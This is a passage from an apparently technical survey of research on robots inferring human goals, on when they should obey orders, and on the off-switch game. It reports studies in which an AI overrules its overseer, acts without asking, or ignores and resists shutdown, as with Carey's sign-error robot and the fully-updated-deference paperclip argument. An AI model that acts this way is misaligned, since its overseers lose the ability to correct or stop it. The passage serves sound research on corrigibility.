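Suppose the robot considers two goals equally likely, and each favors a different one of two routes by 1 unit. A perfectly reliable answer about which route is better would provide one bit of information, enough to identify the goal. An answer from someone with β = 10 provides almost one bit, compared with about 0.16 bits at β = 1 and 0.002 at β = 0.1. A robot that assumes β̂ = 1 for a person whose β is really 10 therefore expects to learn only about a sixth as much from the answer as it actually would, and may ask a different question instead.

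Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person whose β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. For this person, a default of 1 overestimates β tenfold for demonstrations and underestimates it tenfold for comparisons. The researchers tested all four combinations of using the true values or the default to choose questions and to interpret the answers. The true values mattered most for choosing questions, because they led the robot to ask for comparisons. If the robot then interpreted the comparisons with the default, it only gave good answers too little weight.

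The values used for interpretation mattered more when the default was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Even with the default, the robot mostly asked for demonstrations, the most reliable feedback available. But it interpreted them with a β̂ ten times too high, so it inferred the reward poorly.

The best question depends on β even when the person is equally rational in every kind of feedback. At a high β, demonstrations are the most informative because each is a choice among all possible routes. At a low β, a person with so many options will often choose one that reveals little about the goal, so a comparison works better because it offers only two routes that would reveal a lot. With a less reliable person, it may therefore be better to start with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues had earlier found that a robot should start with demonstrations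 and refine its estimate with comparisons, but their robot treated every answer as faultless.

### Misjudging how well she picks the kind of feedback

When an owner can either push a robot's arm or switch the robot off, her choice between the two gives the robot extra evidence. Switching it off suggests that no push would have led to a better outcome, but only if she is good at making that choice and didn't just hit the nearest button. In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues model this skill with its own rationality coefficient, β₀. The probability that she picks a kind of feedback is proportional to exp(β₀ × the reward she can expect from using it).

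They tested the idea in a gridworld with lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot's route or turn it off. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so turning the robot off was best. In another, a correction was best. A robot that considered which kind of feedback the person chose learned more about the reward than one that ignored this choice, and had lower regret on new grids. Its advantage grew with β₀ and disappeared at β₀ = 0, where the person picks the kind of feedback at random.

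Those tests gave the robot the correct β₀. Jeon and colleagues then varied the robot's assumed value from 0 to 10 for simulated people with true values of 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5, averaging over 50 random reward functions. A wrong estimate did the most harm when the person chose at random and the robot assumed she had chosen with skill. The robot's beliefs ended up far from those it would have formed with the correct value, and its expected regret was high. When the person had at least moderate skill, a wrong estimate barely changed the robot's beliefs. The researchers conclude that when a person is poor at choosing which type of feedback to give, it is safer for the robot to ignore that choice.

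They also found that the true β₀ didn't necessarily give the lowest expected regret. Their explanation is that the true value determines how often the person gives each kind of feedback, and matching it doesn't guarantee the best result. Their way of calculating regret probably contributes, because they average over the whole posterior, as if the robot drew a goal at random according to its beliefs and acted on it. Such a robot can do better by being more confident than the evidence warrants, because it then acts on unlikely goals less often. A robot that picks the action with the best expected outcome under correct beliefs can't improve its average result by distorting those beliefs. So the finding doesn't imply that designers should prefer a wrong estimate to a correct one.

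### Which error costs more

A wrong β̂ is sometimes harmless, because the learner can compensate by rescaling its rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, under the Boltzmann model, a wrong β̂ does not change how the learner ranks courses of action, provided the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the same result for β̂, but find that other mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

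Real learners have limited data, and many also limit the size of the reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider only rewards up to a fixed size. Their guarantees still hold when the assumed β is wrong, but with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the length of the reward vector at 1, so their robot couldn't rescale the reward to compensate for a wrong β̂. Their results may therefore overstate how much over-trust harms learners that can rescale.

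Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of demonstrations as well as β̂. They simulated demonstrators at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and trained a learner on each one under each of the four assumed levels. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator assigned to the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when β̂ was deliberately set below β. The pattern changed with more demonstrations, but overall, slightly underestimating β was better than overestimating it.

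Ghosal and colleagues likewise advise underestimating β when no accurate estimate is available. Griffith and colleagues, who designed Advise, recommend using the closest overestimate of C. The experiments behind these recommendations differ in several ways.

| | Griffith and colleagues | Ghosal and colleagues | Bajgar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner infers | Best action in each situation | Reward function | Reward function |
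| Other source of reward | The game's own rewards | None | None |
| Feedback | Labels on half the steps in 300 games | Five answers | 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations |
| Main measure | Reward earned while learning | Regret after learning | Probability of the best action |
| Safer error | Slight overestimate | Underestimate | Slight underestimate |

Much of the disagreement about under-trust arises because the learner in Advise also gets rewards from the game. It weighs the overseer's labels against what it has learned by playing, so if it gives the labels too little weight, it wastes good advice. In the gridworld, the five answers are the robot's only evidence about the reward, so its best guess can still be roughly right even if it gives all of them too little weight.

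The amount of feedback explains much of the disagreement about over-trust. Advise soon collected several labels for each common action, so mistakes could cancel out. With only five answers, mistakes are unlikely to cancel out, and a serious one can lead the learner to nearly rule out the true goal. The measures also favour different errors. Committing early can increase the reward earned while learning, even if the learner's confidence is partly unjustified, but speed brings no advantage when regret is measured after learning.

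The case for underestimating the overseer's rationality is stronger when a robot infers a goal from a few answers and has no other evidence to correct it. The case for overestimating it rests on the narrow test of Advise, and Erskine and colleagues' later results point the other way. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies wrong assumptions about the options the overseer was choosing from. It finds that some of these assumptions do much less harm than others and similarly suggests designers might deliberately err towards those.

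Underestimating β is less safe for a robot that chooses its own questions. If it sets β̂ too low for comparisons alone, it may neglect the most reliable feedback its owner can give. Lowering β̂ by the same factor for every kind of feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because which kind is most informative also depends on the overall level. A robot that does this as a precaution may ask for comparisons when a demonstration would have taught it more.

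## Deciding whether to obey an order

A robot can use what it has learned about its owner's wishes to judge her next instruction. Suppose she tells it to put a glass on the shelf after weeks of having it put glasses in the cupboard. The robot can obey, or it can conclude that she misspoke and use the cupboard anyway. Its estimate of how often she errs helps determine whether it follows her order.

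*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this choice. In each round, the overseer orders an action, and the robot then chooses which action to carry out. They share the same reward, but only the overseer knows what it is. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a shelf's height or its distance from the sink. The robot can see the features but has to infer the weights from the overseer's orders. The overseer is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she is more likely to order better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot's uncertainty falls as it learns from her orders, whereas an earlier model, the off-switch game, took that uncertainty as given. For simplicity, Milli and colleagues assume that the robot's actions in one round don't affect the next.

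### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it does what the overseer ordered. Its autonomy advantage, Δ, is the extra reward it can expect compared with following the order:

Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action].

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

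If the robot's model is correct, its best policy is to average the weights over its posterior and take the action that scores highest under that average. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one, although it will overrule some good orders. The ordered action is always among its options, so it departs from the order only when it expects another action to do better, and with a correct model those expectations are right on average.

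This policy amounts to blind obedience only if the overseer never errs. Otherwise, its advantage over obedience depends on how much value her mistakes lose. Suppose she chooses between two places for a glass, and one is better by 1 unit. With β = 3, she picks the wrong one 5 per cent of the time, so an obedient robot loses about 0.05 units per order. With β = 1, she is wrong 27 per cent of the time and the robot loses about 0.27 units. These losses are the most a robot could avoid by acting on its own judgment.

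A less rational overseer also teaches the robot less per order. A robot that starts with no information about the right place needs about two orders to become 99 per cent sure of it when β = 3, and about ten when β = 1. Obedience loses the most at β = 0, half a unit per order, but those orders contain no information that would let the robot do better. Simulations by Milli and colleagues show the same trade-off. When the overseer is more error-prone, the robot's advantage over always obeying rises more slowly but ends up higher.

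The robot becomes less obedient as it learns. Any method whose estimates converge on the true weights eventually reaches the maximum advantage, and by then the robot follows an order only if the order is for the best available action.

### When a wrong β̂ cancels out

Averaging over a posterior can take a lot of computation. A robot needs less computation if it ignores any prior belief about the weights and uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the single set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot takes the same actions whatever β̂ it assumes.

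The proof relies on β and the reward entering the Boltzmann formula only as a product. Suppose that over four evenings the owner orders the robot to put the glasses in the cupboard three times and on the shelf once. Let d be the reward for the cupboard minus the reward for the shelf. The best fit gives a cupboard order a probability of three quarters, which requires β̂·d to equal log 3, or about 1.10. A robot that assumes a lower β̂ infers a larger d, but it still concludes that the cupboard is better.

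A robot that averages over a prior might consider only two goals, one where the cupboard is better by 1 unit and one where the shelf is better by 1 unit. It starts out 90 per cent sure of the shelf because its previous owner kept glasses there. Each cupboard order multiplies the odds that the cupboard is better by exp(β̂), and each shelf order divides them by the same amount, so the orders from the four evenings together multiply the odds by exp(2β̂).

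| Assumed β̂ | Maximum-likelihood estimate of d | Its choice | Probability of cupboard, starting from 10% | Choice with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.20 | Cupboard | 23% | Shelf |
| 1 | 1.10 | Cupboard | 45% | Shelf |
| 2 | 0.55 | Cupboard | 86% | Cupboard |

The robot with a prior changes its choice at a β̂ of about 1.1. Below that, it disobeys even if the owner's latest order was for the cupboard. A very high β̂ doesn't guarantee obedience either, because when her orders conflict, the robot gives her past mistakes as much weight as her latest order and may overrule a sound order.

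Milli and colleagues suggest that this result may explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which in their model is maximum likelihood with β̂ = 1, works well in practice. They also take it as a reason to prefer the maximum likelihood robot, which needs less computation, since the theoretically optimal robot is optimal only when β̂ is right.

The invariance fails when the reward can't be freely rescaled, as in the gridworld of Ghosal and colleagues. Villin and colleagues give the condition for a learner with a cap on the size of the reward: the true reward multiplied by β/β̂ must fit under the cap. A robot that assumes β̂ = 1 for an overseer with β = 10 needs a reward ten times its true size, so only under-trust runs into the cap. The maximum-likelihood robot also needs a cap, at least early on, because after a single order, larger weights nearly always make that order more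 probable, and there is no best estimate until the orders conflict. Milli and colleagues limit the weights to a very large size, and while the estimate is at that limit, the invariance is only approximate.

A wrong β̂ can also change the robot's choice when it takes orders from more than one person, just as it can with two kinds of feedback. Suppose the owner, with β = 2, orders the glasses into the cupboard once, and her young son, with β = 0.5, orders them onto the shelf three times. With the correct values, the maximum-likelihood robot chooses the cupboard, because her one order has a weight of 2 and his three add up to 1.5. If it assumes the same β̂ for both, it chooses the shelf, because he gave three orders and she gave one. Doubling both values would not change the choice, because only their ratio matters.

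*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that knows each teacher's rationality, β, and chooses which teacher to ask. A less rational teacher is often more informative. A faultless teacher always prefers the better of two options, however close they are, while a teacher who sometimes mixes them up reveals that the gap is small. The learner must know β to infer this, because a careless teacher could mix up the options just as often when the gap is large. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead describes a way to estimate annotators' rationality and the reward together.

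Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for tasks with many steps and unlimited data, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can still identify the best behaviour when the overseer's errors don't follow the Boltzmann formula. She only needs to have some chance of taking every action and to take the best ones most often. A learner that assumes she is faultless has no such guarantee if she departs from that assumption at all. The guarantee also fails if the learner is wrong about how much she discounts future rewards or what her actions lead to.

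### Features the robot can't see

The maximum-likelihood robot is far more sensitive to a wrong list of features. Milli and colleagues simulated an overseer choosing among 10 actions described by 10 features. They drew the weights and feature values at random and set β to 0.5. This makes the overseer fairly competent, since two randomly chosen actions typically differ by four or five units, and at a gap of 4.5 she would prefer the better one about 90 per cent of the time.

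When the robot lacked some of the features, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could fall below zero. Suppose the robot can compare shelves only by height. It will rank either the top or the bottom shelf best, depending on whether height is good or bad, and no weight on height makes the middle shelf best. The robot will therefore never obey an order to use the middle shelf, even if the owner chose it because it is the only one with a light. Milli and colleagues call an order undominated if some set of weights would make it the best choice, and a robot that acts on inferred weights can follow only undominated orders.

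By a rough calculation for these settings, an average order is worth about two thirds as much as the best action. A robot that acts on its own estimate, and has perfectly learned the weights of the features it can see, does worse than an obedient one if it sees only four of the ten features, about equally well if it sees five, and clearly better if it sees eight or nine. This assumes that all features matter about equally. Missing a single feature can do much more damage if it is the one the owner cares about most.

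Surplus features had the opposite effect, making the robot more obedient than one with the correct list, because the extra weights gave it more ways to make sense of an order. The robot still reached the maximum advantage in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore advise giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

### The obedient trial period

They also propose a way for the robot to notice that features are missing. It relies on another property of maximum likelihood. If the limit on the weights is generous enough, a robot that uses maximum likelihood obeys any undominated first order. No other robot that acts on inferred weights is more obedient to a first order, and one that uses a prior may refuse it.

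The robot begins by obeying every order for a fixed number of rounds, ten in the simulations. For each of these orders, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. With the right features, it should almost always find that it would have. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is noticeably below one, the robot concludes that its features are wrong and obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate. In the simulations, this robot earned more than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and did just as well when none were.

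The test's power depends on the number of available actions. If ten actions are described by nine or more features, then barring coincidences in the numbers, all of them are undominated, because there are enough weights to make any one of them score highest. A robot missing one of the ten relevant features still has nine, so it passes every time. A robot with twenty irrelevant features and none of the relevant ones also passes every time, so following the advice to add surplus features can disable the test.

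If there are many more actions than features, the test can fail in the other direction. An owner who cares only about height may order the middle shelf by mistake. A few such orders would make a robot with the correct features obey her permanently, even though error-prone overseers eventually have the most to gain from a robot's autonomy.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a different kind of counterexample. The overseer repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but a programming error makes the robot treat them as the same action. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the trial, and then carries out the bad action every time. The trial compares her orders with the robot's description of the options, so it can't reveal a fault in that description.

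Carey also shows that a robot whose model of the overseer is nearly right can still do serious harm if its reward function is wrong. In his example, one action is worth 1 unit. Another is worth 2 in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, and only the overseer knows which case applies. One robot in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. A robot with the error rates the risky action higher in both cases, so it takes that action whatever she orders and whatever it has inferred from her. This leads to the −50 outcome 5 per cent of the time, an average loss of 2.5 units, which is more than she could gain from all the other cases. Milli and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply because it requires a correct posterior.

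### Erring towards obedience

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience. They argue that real models of people will be wrong, and that a wrong model can turn the autonomy advantage into a loss. Their simulations support this for robots whose models are missing features, but don't show how often real robots lack important features or how badly real people's orders turn out.

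The conclusion also depends on how much harm a robot can do by obeying a mistaken order. In the model, the overseer's errors follow the Boltzmann formula, which makes worse errors less likely, so disastrous orders are rare and obedience is a fairly safe fallback. Obedience is less safe if slips of the tongue are just as likely when the stakes are high as when they are low. Milli and colleagues open with such a case, in which a child accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual.

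The overseer in the model also knows exactly what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and studies a person who is still learning which options she likes, while the robot sees her choices but not how much she enjoyed them. A person who does better alone doesn't necessarily do better with the robot's help, because the robot benefits from behaviour that reveals what she has experienced. A single error rate doesn't measure how much her behaviour reveals.

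Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study another way a robot can end up overruling a person. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and two blocks remain. The first possible shape needs both blocks on the side, and the second needs one on the side and one on top. A faultless builder would always put the next block on the side for the first shape and would do so half the time for the second, so seeing the person do this can at most double the odds of the first shape. If she wants the first shape and the robot starts out 25 per cent sure of it, her move makes the robot at most 40 per cent sure, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. No β̂ is high enough to prevent this if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape. An order would have settled the matter by naming the robot's action, but here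 the robot has to infer its own move from hers.

Their solution is for the robot to treat her move as a deliberate signal. If she wanted the second shape, she could just as easily have put her block on top, so the robot infers from a block on the side that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this identifies the goal in one step, whatever the robot believed before, if every goal has its own signal that takes no extra effort and the person is perfectly rational. Treating her move as deliberate also assumes more about her. If she wants the second shape but puts her block on the side without thinking, the robot will build the first. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers had pointed out this sensitivity, but argue that such a robot gives people more control over the outcome.

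Assumptions about the person also matter in larger simulations. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes assistants for a building task, each trained with one of eight models of a human builder and then tested with all eight. The assistants trained with models of a rational or Boltzmann-rational builder performed worst. This shows that they coped poorly with other kinds of behaviour, but all the builders in this comparison were simulated, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be with real people.

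Disobedience can also leave the task unfinished. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) models a human leader and an assistant who have different information, where the assistant can override the leader to prevent harm. The paper identifies "safety traps", in which the pair avoid harm indefinitely but never reach the leader's goal.

A robot that can talk can also ask the human whether she meant the order. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot designed to increase what people are able to achieve. In a minimal version of the model where the human errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot asks for confirmation twice before it obeys. If her answers are independent and the robot initially considers the order equally likely to be right or wrong, an order she confirms twice is wrong about once in 730 times. If her true error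 rate is 30 per cent, it is wrong about once in 14. Her answers are not independent if the same mistake affects all of them. For example, if she has mistaken the crystal for tumblers, she will probably confirm the order both times.

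## Deciding whether to let the overseer stop it

Suppose the household robot is about to run the dishwasher with the crystal inside. It can tell its owner first and give her a chance to stop it, or it can just start. A robot that wants what she wants seems to have good reason to tell her, but she may stop it when she shouldn't, so its choice depends on how often it thinks she makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this problem to a single decision. The robot is considering an action worth U to its owner. She knows U and the robot doesn't, but it wants U to be high. It has three options:

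- act at once, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead (U) or switches it off (0).

Acting at once bypasses her oversight, whether the robot disables the switch or just doesn't ask.

If the owner never errs, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting at once or switching off. She stops only actions with a negative U, which the robot also aims to avoid. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. This holds only because her decision depends on U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be a gamble between acting and switching off, and could never beat the better of the two. If the owner sometimes errs, the value of waiting falls somewhere between these two cases.

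### How uncertainty and errors trade off

Let π(U) be the probability that the owner lets an action worth U go ahead, and let Δ now stand for the robot's incentive to wait, meaning the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative. If the robot's belief about U is a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction).

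She corrects the robot when she overrules what it would have done alone, either by stopping an action it expected to be good or by allowing one it expected to be bad. If her decisions had nothing to do with U, each correction would reduce utility by |μ| on average, so the second term is the expected loss from random interference.

The first term measures how much the robot gains because her decisions aren't random. The slope π′(U) measures how much more likely she is to allow an action when its value rises slightly. The formula multiplies the average slope by σ² because her reaction is more useful when the robot is less certain of the action's value.

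Suppose the owner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and the robot expects the action to be worth μ = 1. If σ = 2, the first term is about 0.56 and the second 0.35, so the robot waits and expects to gain about 0.2. If σ = 1, the terms are 0.18 and 0.30, so it acts. A wrong β̂ can also make the robot act. With σ = 2 and β̂ = 0.2, it calculates the terms as 0.19 and 0.45, so it acts and misses the expected gain of 0.2 from waiting.

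Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should sometimes act without giving a human the chance to switch it off. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler's decision would reveal almost nothing about whether it is driving well.

A designer can protect the off switch by making the robot more uncertain, which strengthens its incentive to wait, but this also makes the robot less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

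### The hotel example

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) extends an example from Russell that helps show the role of the error rate. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks and Alice never errs, she has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

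Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. She approves good bookings with probability 1 − ε and bad ones, which cost her 20 on average, with probability ε. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 30 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 20 × ε = 18 − 26ε.

This is more than 10 only if ε is below 8/26, or about 31 per cent.

The same calculation works for any belief. Let G be the expected gain from acting, which is the probability that the action is good times its average value when it is. Let H be the expected harm, calculated the same way for bad outcomes. Acting is worth G − H and waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εH, so a robot that would otherwise act should wait when

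ε̂ < H / (G + H).

If the expected harm exceeds the expected gain, the robot's alternative is to switch itself off, and the threshold becomes G / (G + H). The threshold is therefore never above one half.

Neth also considers a more confident assistant, whose belief runs from −10 to 90. The table adds a third belief, under which the booking can't be bad. The last column shows the highest overall error rate at which the assistant should still wait, assuming Alice is Boltzmann-rational.

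| Belief about the booking | Expected gain G | Expected harm H | Highest ε̂ for waiting, fixed error rate | Highest overall error rate for waiting, Boltzmann errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% | 36% |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 8% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 0 | Never better | Never better |

The confident assistant waits if it thinks 1% of Alice's answers are wrong, but books without asking if it thinks 2% are. Few estimates of human error are accurate enough to distinguish those rates.

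Under the Boltzmann model, Alice's mistakes do less harm because they fall mostly on bookings that hardly matter to her. If the assistant assumes this pattern but her mistakes are actually equally likely whatever the stakes, it will wait when it shouldn't. With a fixed error rate of 8 per cent, waiting is worth 37.2 to the confident assistant, compared with 40 for booking.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any belief about U and for different error rates on good and bad actions. Suppose Alice stops a good action with probability ε₊ and allows a bad one with probability ε₋. It follows from their result that waiting beats acting when

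ε₊ · G < (1 − ε₋) · H.

The left side is the value Alice destroys by stopping good actions, and the right side is the harm she prevents by stopping bad ones. Even if she catches every bad booking, the confident assistant should ask her only if she rejects no more than one good booking in 81. If she never rejects a good booking, it should ask even if she misses most of the bad ones. A confident robot's decision therefore depends mainly on how often its overseer rejects actions she would have liked, which a single overall error rate can hide.

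### What each mistake costs

The less confident assistant has a threshold of 31 per cent. If Alice's true error rate is 10 per cent but the assistant assumes 35, it books without asking. Booking is worth 10 and asking would have been worth 15.4, so the assistant loses 5.4 by trusting Alice too little.

Now suppose Alice's true error rate is 40 per cent and the assistant assumes it is 10 per cent. The assistant therefore asks her, which is worth 7.6, when booking without asking would have been worth 10, so over-trusting her loses 2.4. Given this belief about the booking, under-trust can lose at most 8, which happens when Alice never errs, and over-trust can lose at most 5 as long as she is right at least half the time.

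The confident assistant, by contrast, loses more by asking Alice when it shouldn't than by failing to ask when it should. It loses only 0.5 if it fails to ask a faultless Alice, but 3.6 if it asks an Alice who errs 10 per cent of the time. All these figures assume that the assistant's belief about the hotel is sound, so they favour acting without her only when it is. If the assistant is sure of a range of −10 to 90 when the evidence supports only −40 to 60, it will book without asking an Alice who errs 10 per cent of the time and lose 5.4, even though its estimate of her error rate is exactly right.

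### Hearing her answer and accepting it

Neth uses the confident assistant to show that uncertainty about what people want doesn't guarantee deference. If there is any chance of a misleading answer, a sufficiently confident robot will act without deferring. Better microphones would prevent some misleading answers, but people also lie, sometimes to themselves, about what they want.

Waiting for the overseer can leave the robot worse off because, as Neth points out, the robot gives up the choice as well as receiving information. This doesn't contradict I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, under which free information shouldn't make a rational decision-maker worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their own result to that theorem. If Alice errs 2 per cent of the time and says no to the confident assistant, there is still a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel. Because the possible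 gain is so much larger than the possible loss, booking is worth about 2.8 on average even after her refusal, so an assistant free to ignore her would book anyway.

One could reply that the assistant is right to do this, since her refusal probably does her more harm than good. Neth accepts that the reasoning is sound if the assistant started from a reasonable belief. But the off-switch game was supposed to help designers who can't write down people's preferences correctly, and there is no reason to think they would find it easier to write down the right starting belief about those preferences.

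A designer could instead fix ε̂ at zero, so the robot never suspects a misleading answer. Neth doubts this would work, because a robot with such a poor model of people would do badly at many of the tasks it is built for. It would also draw the wrong conclusion from every real mistake, as over-trusting learners do.

Neth adds that some robots might not value information. Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it. An agent that suspects it will update incorrectly can also prefer to avoid evidence, and this suspicion is reasonable because exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

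How much this matters depends on the stakes. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the confident assistant expects to gain only 0.32 by not asking, and a wrongly booked hotel does little damage. Neth is concerned with irreversible actions, such as a climate intervention that permanently turns the sky orange, where failing to ask even once could be a disaster.

### Repeated decisions, costly questions and private information

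The original off-switch game lasts one round, and asking the overseer carries no penalty. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) changed both assumptions. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the general framework behind that game, and a corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the first action is bad, but the second might prove good in the remaining 99 rounds, so it stays on and proposes the second action. This happens without either of them making a mistake, because the human had no way to say "not that, but stay on". Adding a third answer with that meaning gives the robot a reason to obey a real shutdown command.

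Longer games also make overseer errors more likely, because a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. A robot that accounts for this should raise its ε̂ for long plans, which makes it more likely to ignore a refusal. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking about small steps instead, but then the robot has to ask constantly. They describe an assistant that checks before it picks up each mug, which would be safe but practically useless.

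If each question lowers the payoff by k, the threshold in the hotel example falls to (H − k) / (G + H). At k = 0.5 the confident assistant has no reason to ask even a faultless Alice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a related result. In its version, the human first sends the robot some of her preferences, such as which amounts of butter make a better risotto, and the robot uses them to estimate how much she values each option. A robot with no uncertainty left never defers to a human who sometimes errs, even when sending messages doesn't lower the payoff. When it does, the robot doesn't defer to a faultless human either.

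They also criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling mistakes as moments when a person pursues the opposite of what she wants. This is an odd model of human error, but the threshold rule doesn't depend on it, because with only two buttons, pursuing the opposite goal has the same result as pressing the wrong button.

A human who reasons well can also make wrong decisions because the robot knows something she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that writes code to delete files on a computer. The code works on only one of two operating systems, the old or the new. Only the human knows which system she has, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely.

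| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. So even if the human is perfectly rational, the assistant won't necessarily always wait for approval.

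Judged by outcomes, the human who is always asked is always wrong about old-system code and always right about new-system code. A single ε̂ fitted to that record would be 50 per cent, which describes neither case. With that estimate, the assistant would have no reason to ask her about new-system code, even though her answers there are always right.

Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often, although the added information never lowers the best result the two can achieve together. If the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, no policy does better than always deferring.

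### When the robot is wrong about more than her error rate

In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's post, one reader argued that the root problem is the robot having a wrong model of the human, or a wrong starting belief about her values, rather than human irrationality itself. The reader reasoned that if the robot knows exactly how the human errs, and its starting belief gives enough weight to what she really values, it can allow for her mistakes and things go mostly well. Freedman agreed that a wrong model or starting belief is a severe problem and doubted that anyone could eliminate it, so she preferred to look for methods that tolerate a wrong model of people.

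The hotel figures support the reader's view, since an assistant with an unsound belief goes wrong even when ε̂ is correct. The two faults can also reinforce each other. Another comment on the same post imagines an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream and, when she asks for chocolate, concludes that she is biased against admitting what she really likes. A confident robot can dismiss any correction as a mistake. If it then raises its estimate of her error rate, each valid correction leads it to give the next one less weight.

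An AI that trusts its overseer more may still ignore a shutdown command. Carey's robot with the sign error assumes its overseer errs less than 1 per cent of the time. When Carey adds a shutdown command to the game, the robot also ignores that, because no preference it considers possible makes the risky action bad.

A related objection is that the robot's incentive to wait comes from its uncertainty, which shrinks as it learns. The third row of the hotel table shows the end of this process, where the assistant is sure the booking is good and gains nothing by asking. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that has somehow learned to want paperclips in people's favourite colour. While the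 AI doesn't know the colour, it might let people shut it down, because they would probably go on to make something in the right colour. But it would do better to resist shutdown, find out the colour and then make the paperclips.

If the robot's final belief about people's values is correct, resisting shutdown does no harm because there is no mistake left for them to correct. The danger is that the robot becomes certain of something false. It can also resist before it finishes learning, because a robot that expects to know enough later has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

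Russell disputed the argument in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten reports, saying that an AI of this kind would still let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper. He also argued that designing a procedure for learning human values is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than a guess at one answer. Yudkowsky accepted that such a procedure is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but argued that if the procedure leads to the wrong values, the AI will pursue those and have no reason to accept shutdown.

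Both claims can be true. The off-switch theorem applies to a robot that hasn't ruled out the truth and whose overseer doesn't err, while Yudkowsky's objection is about a robot that has ruled out the truth. Designers want an off switch mainly for the second kind of robot.

### Deference fixed by rule

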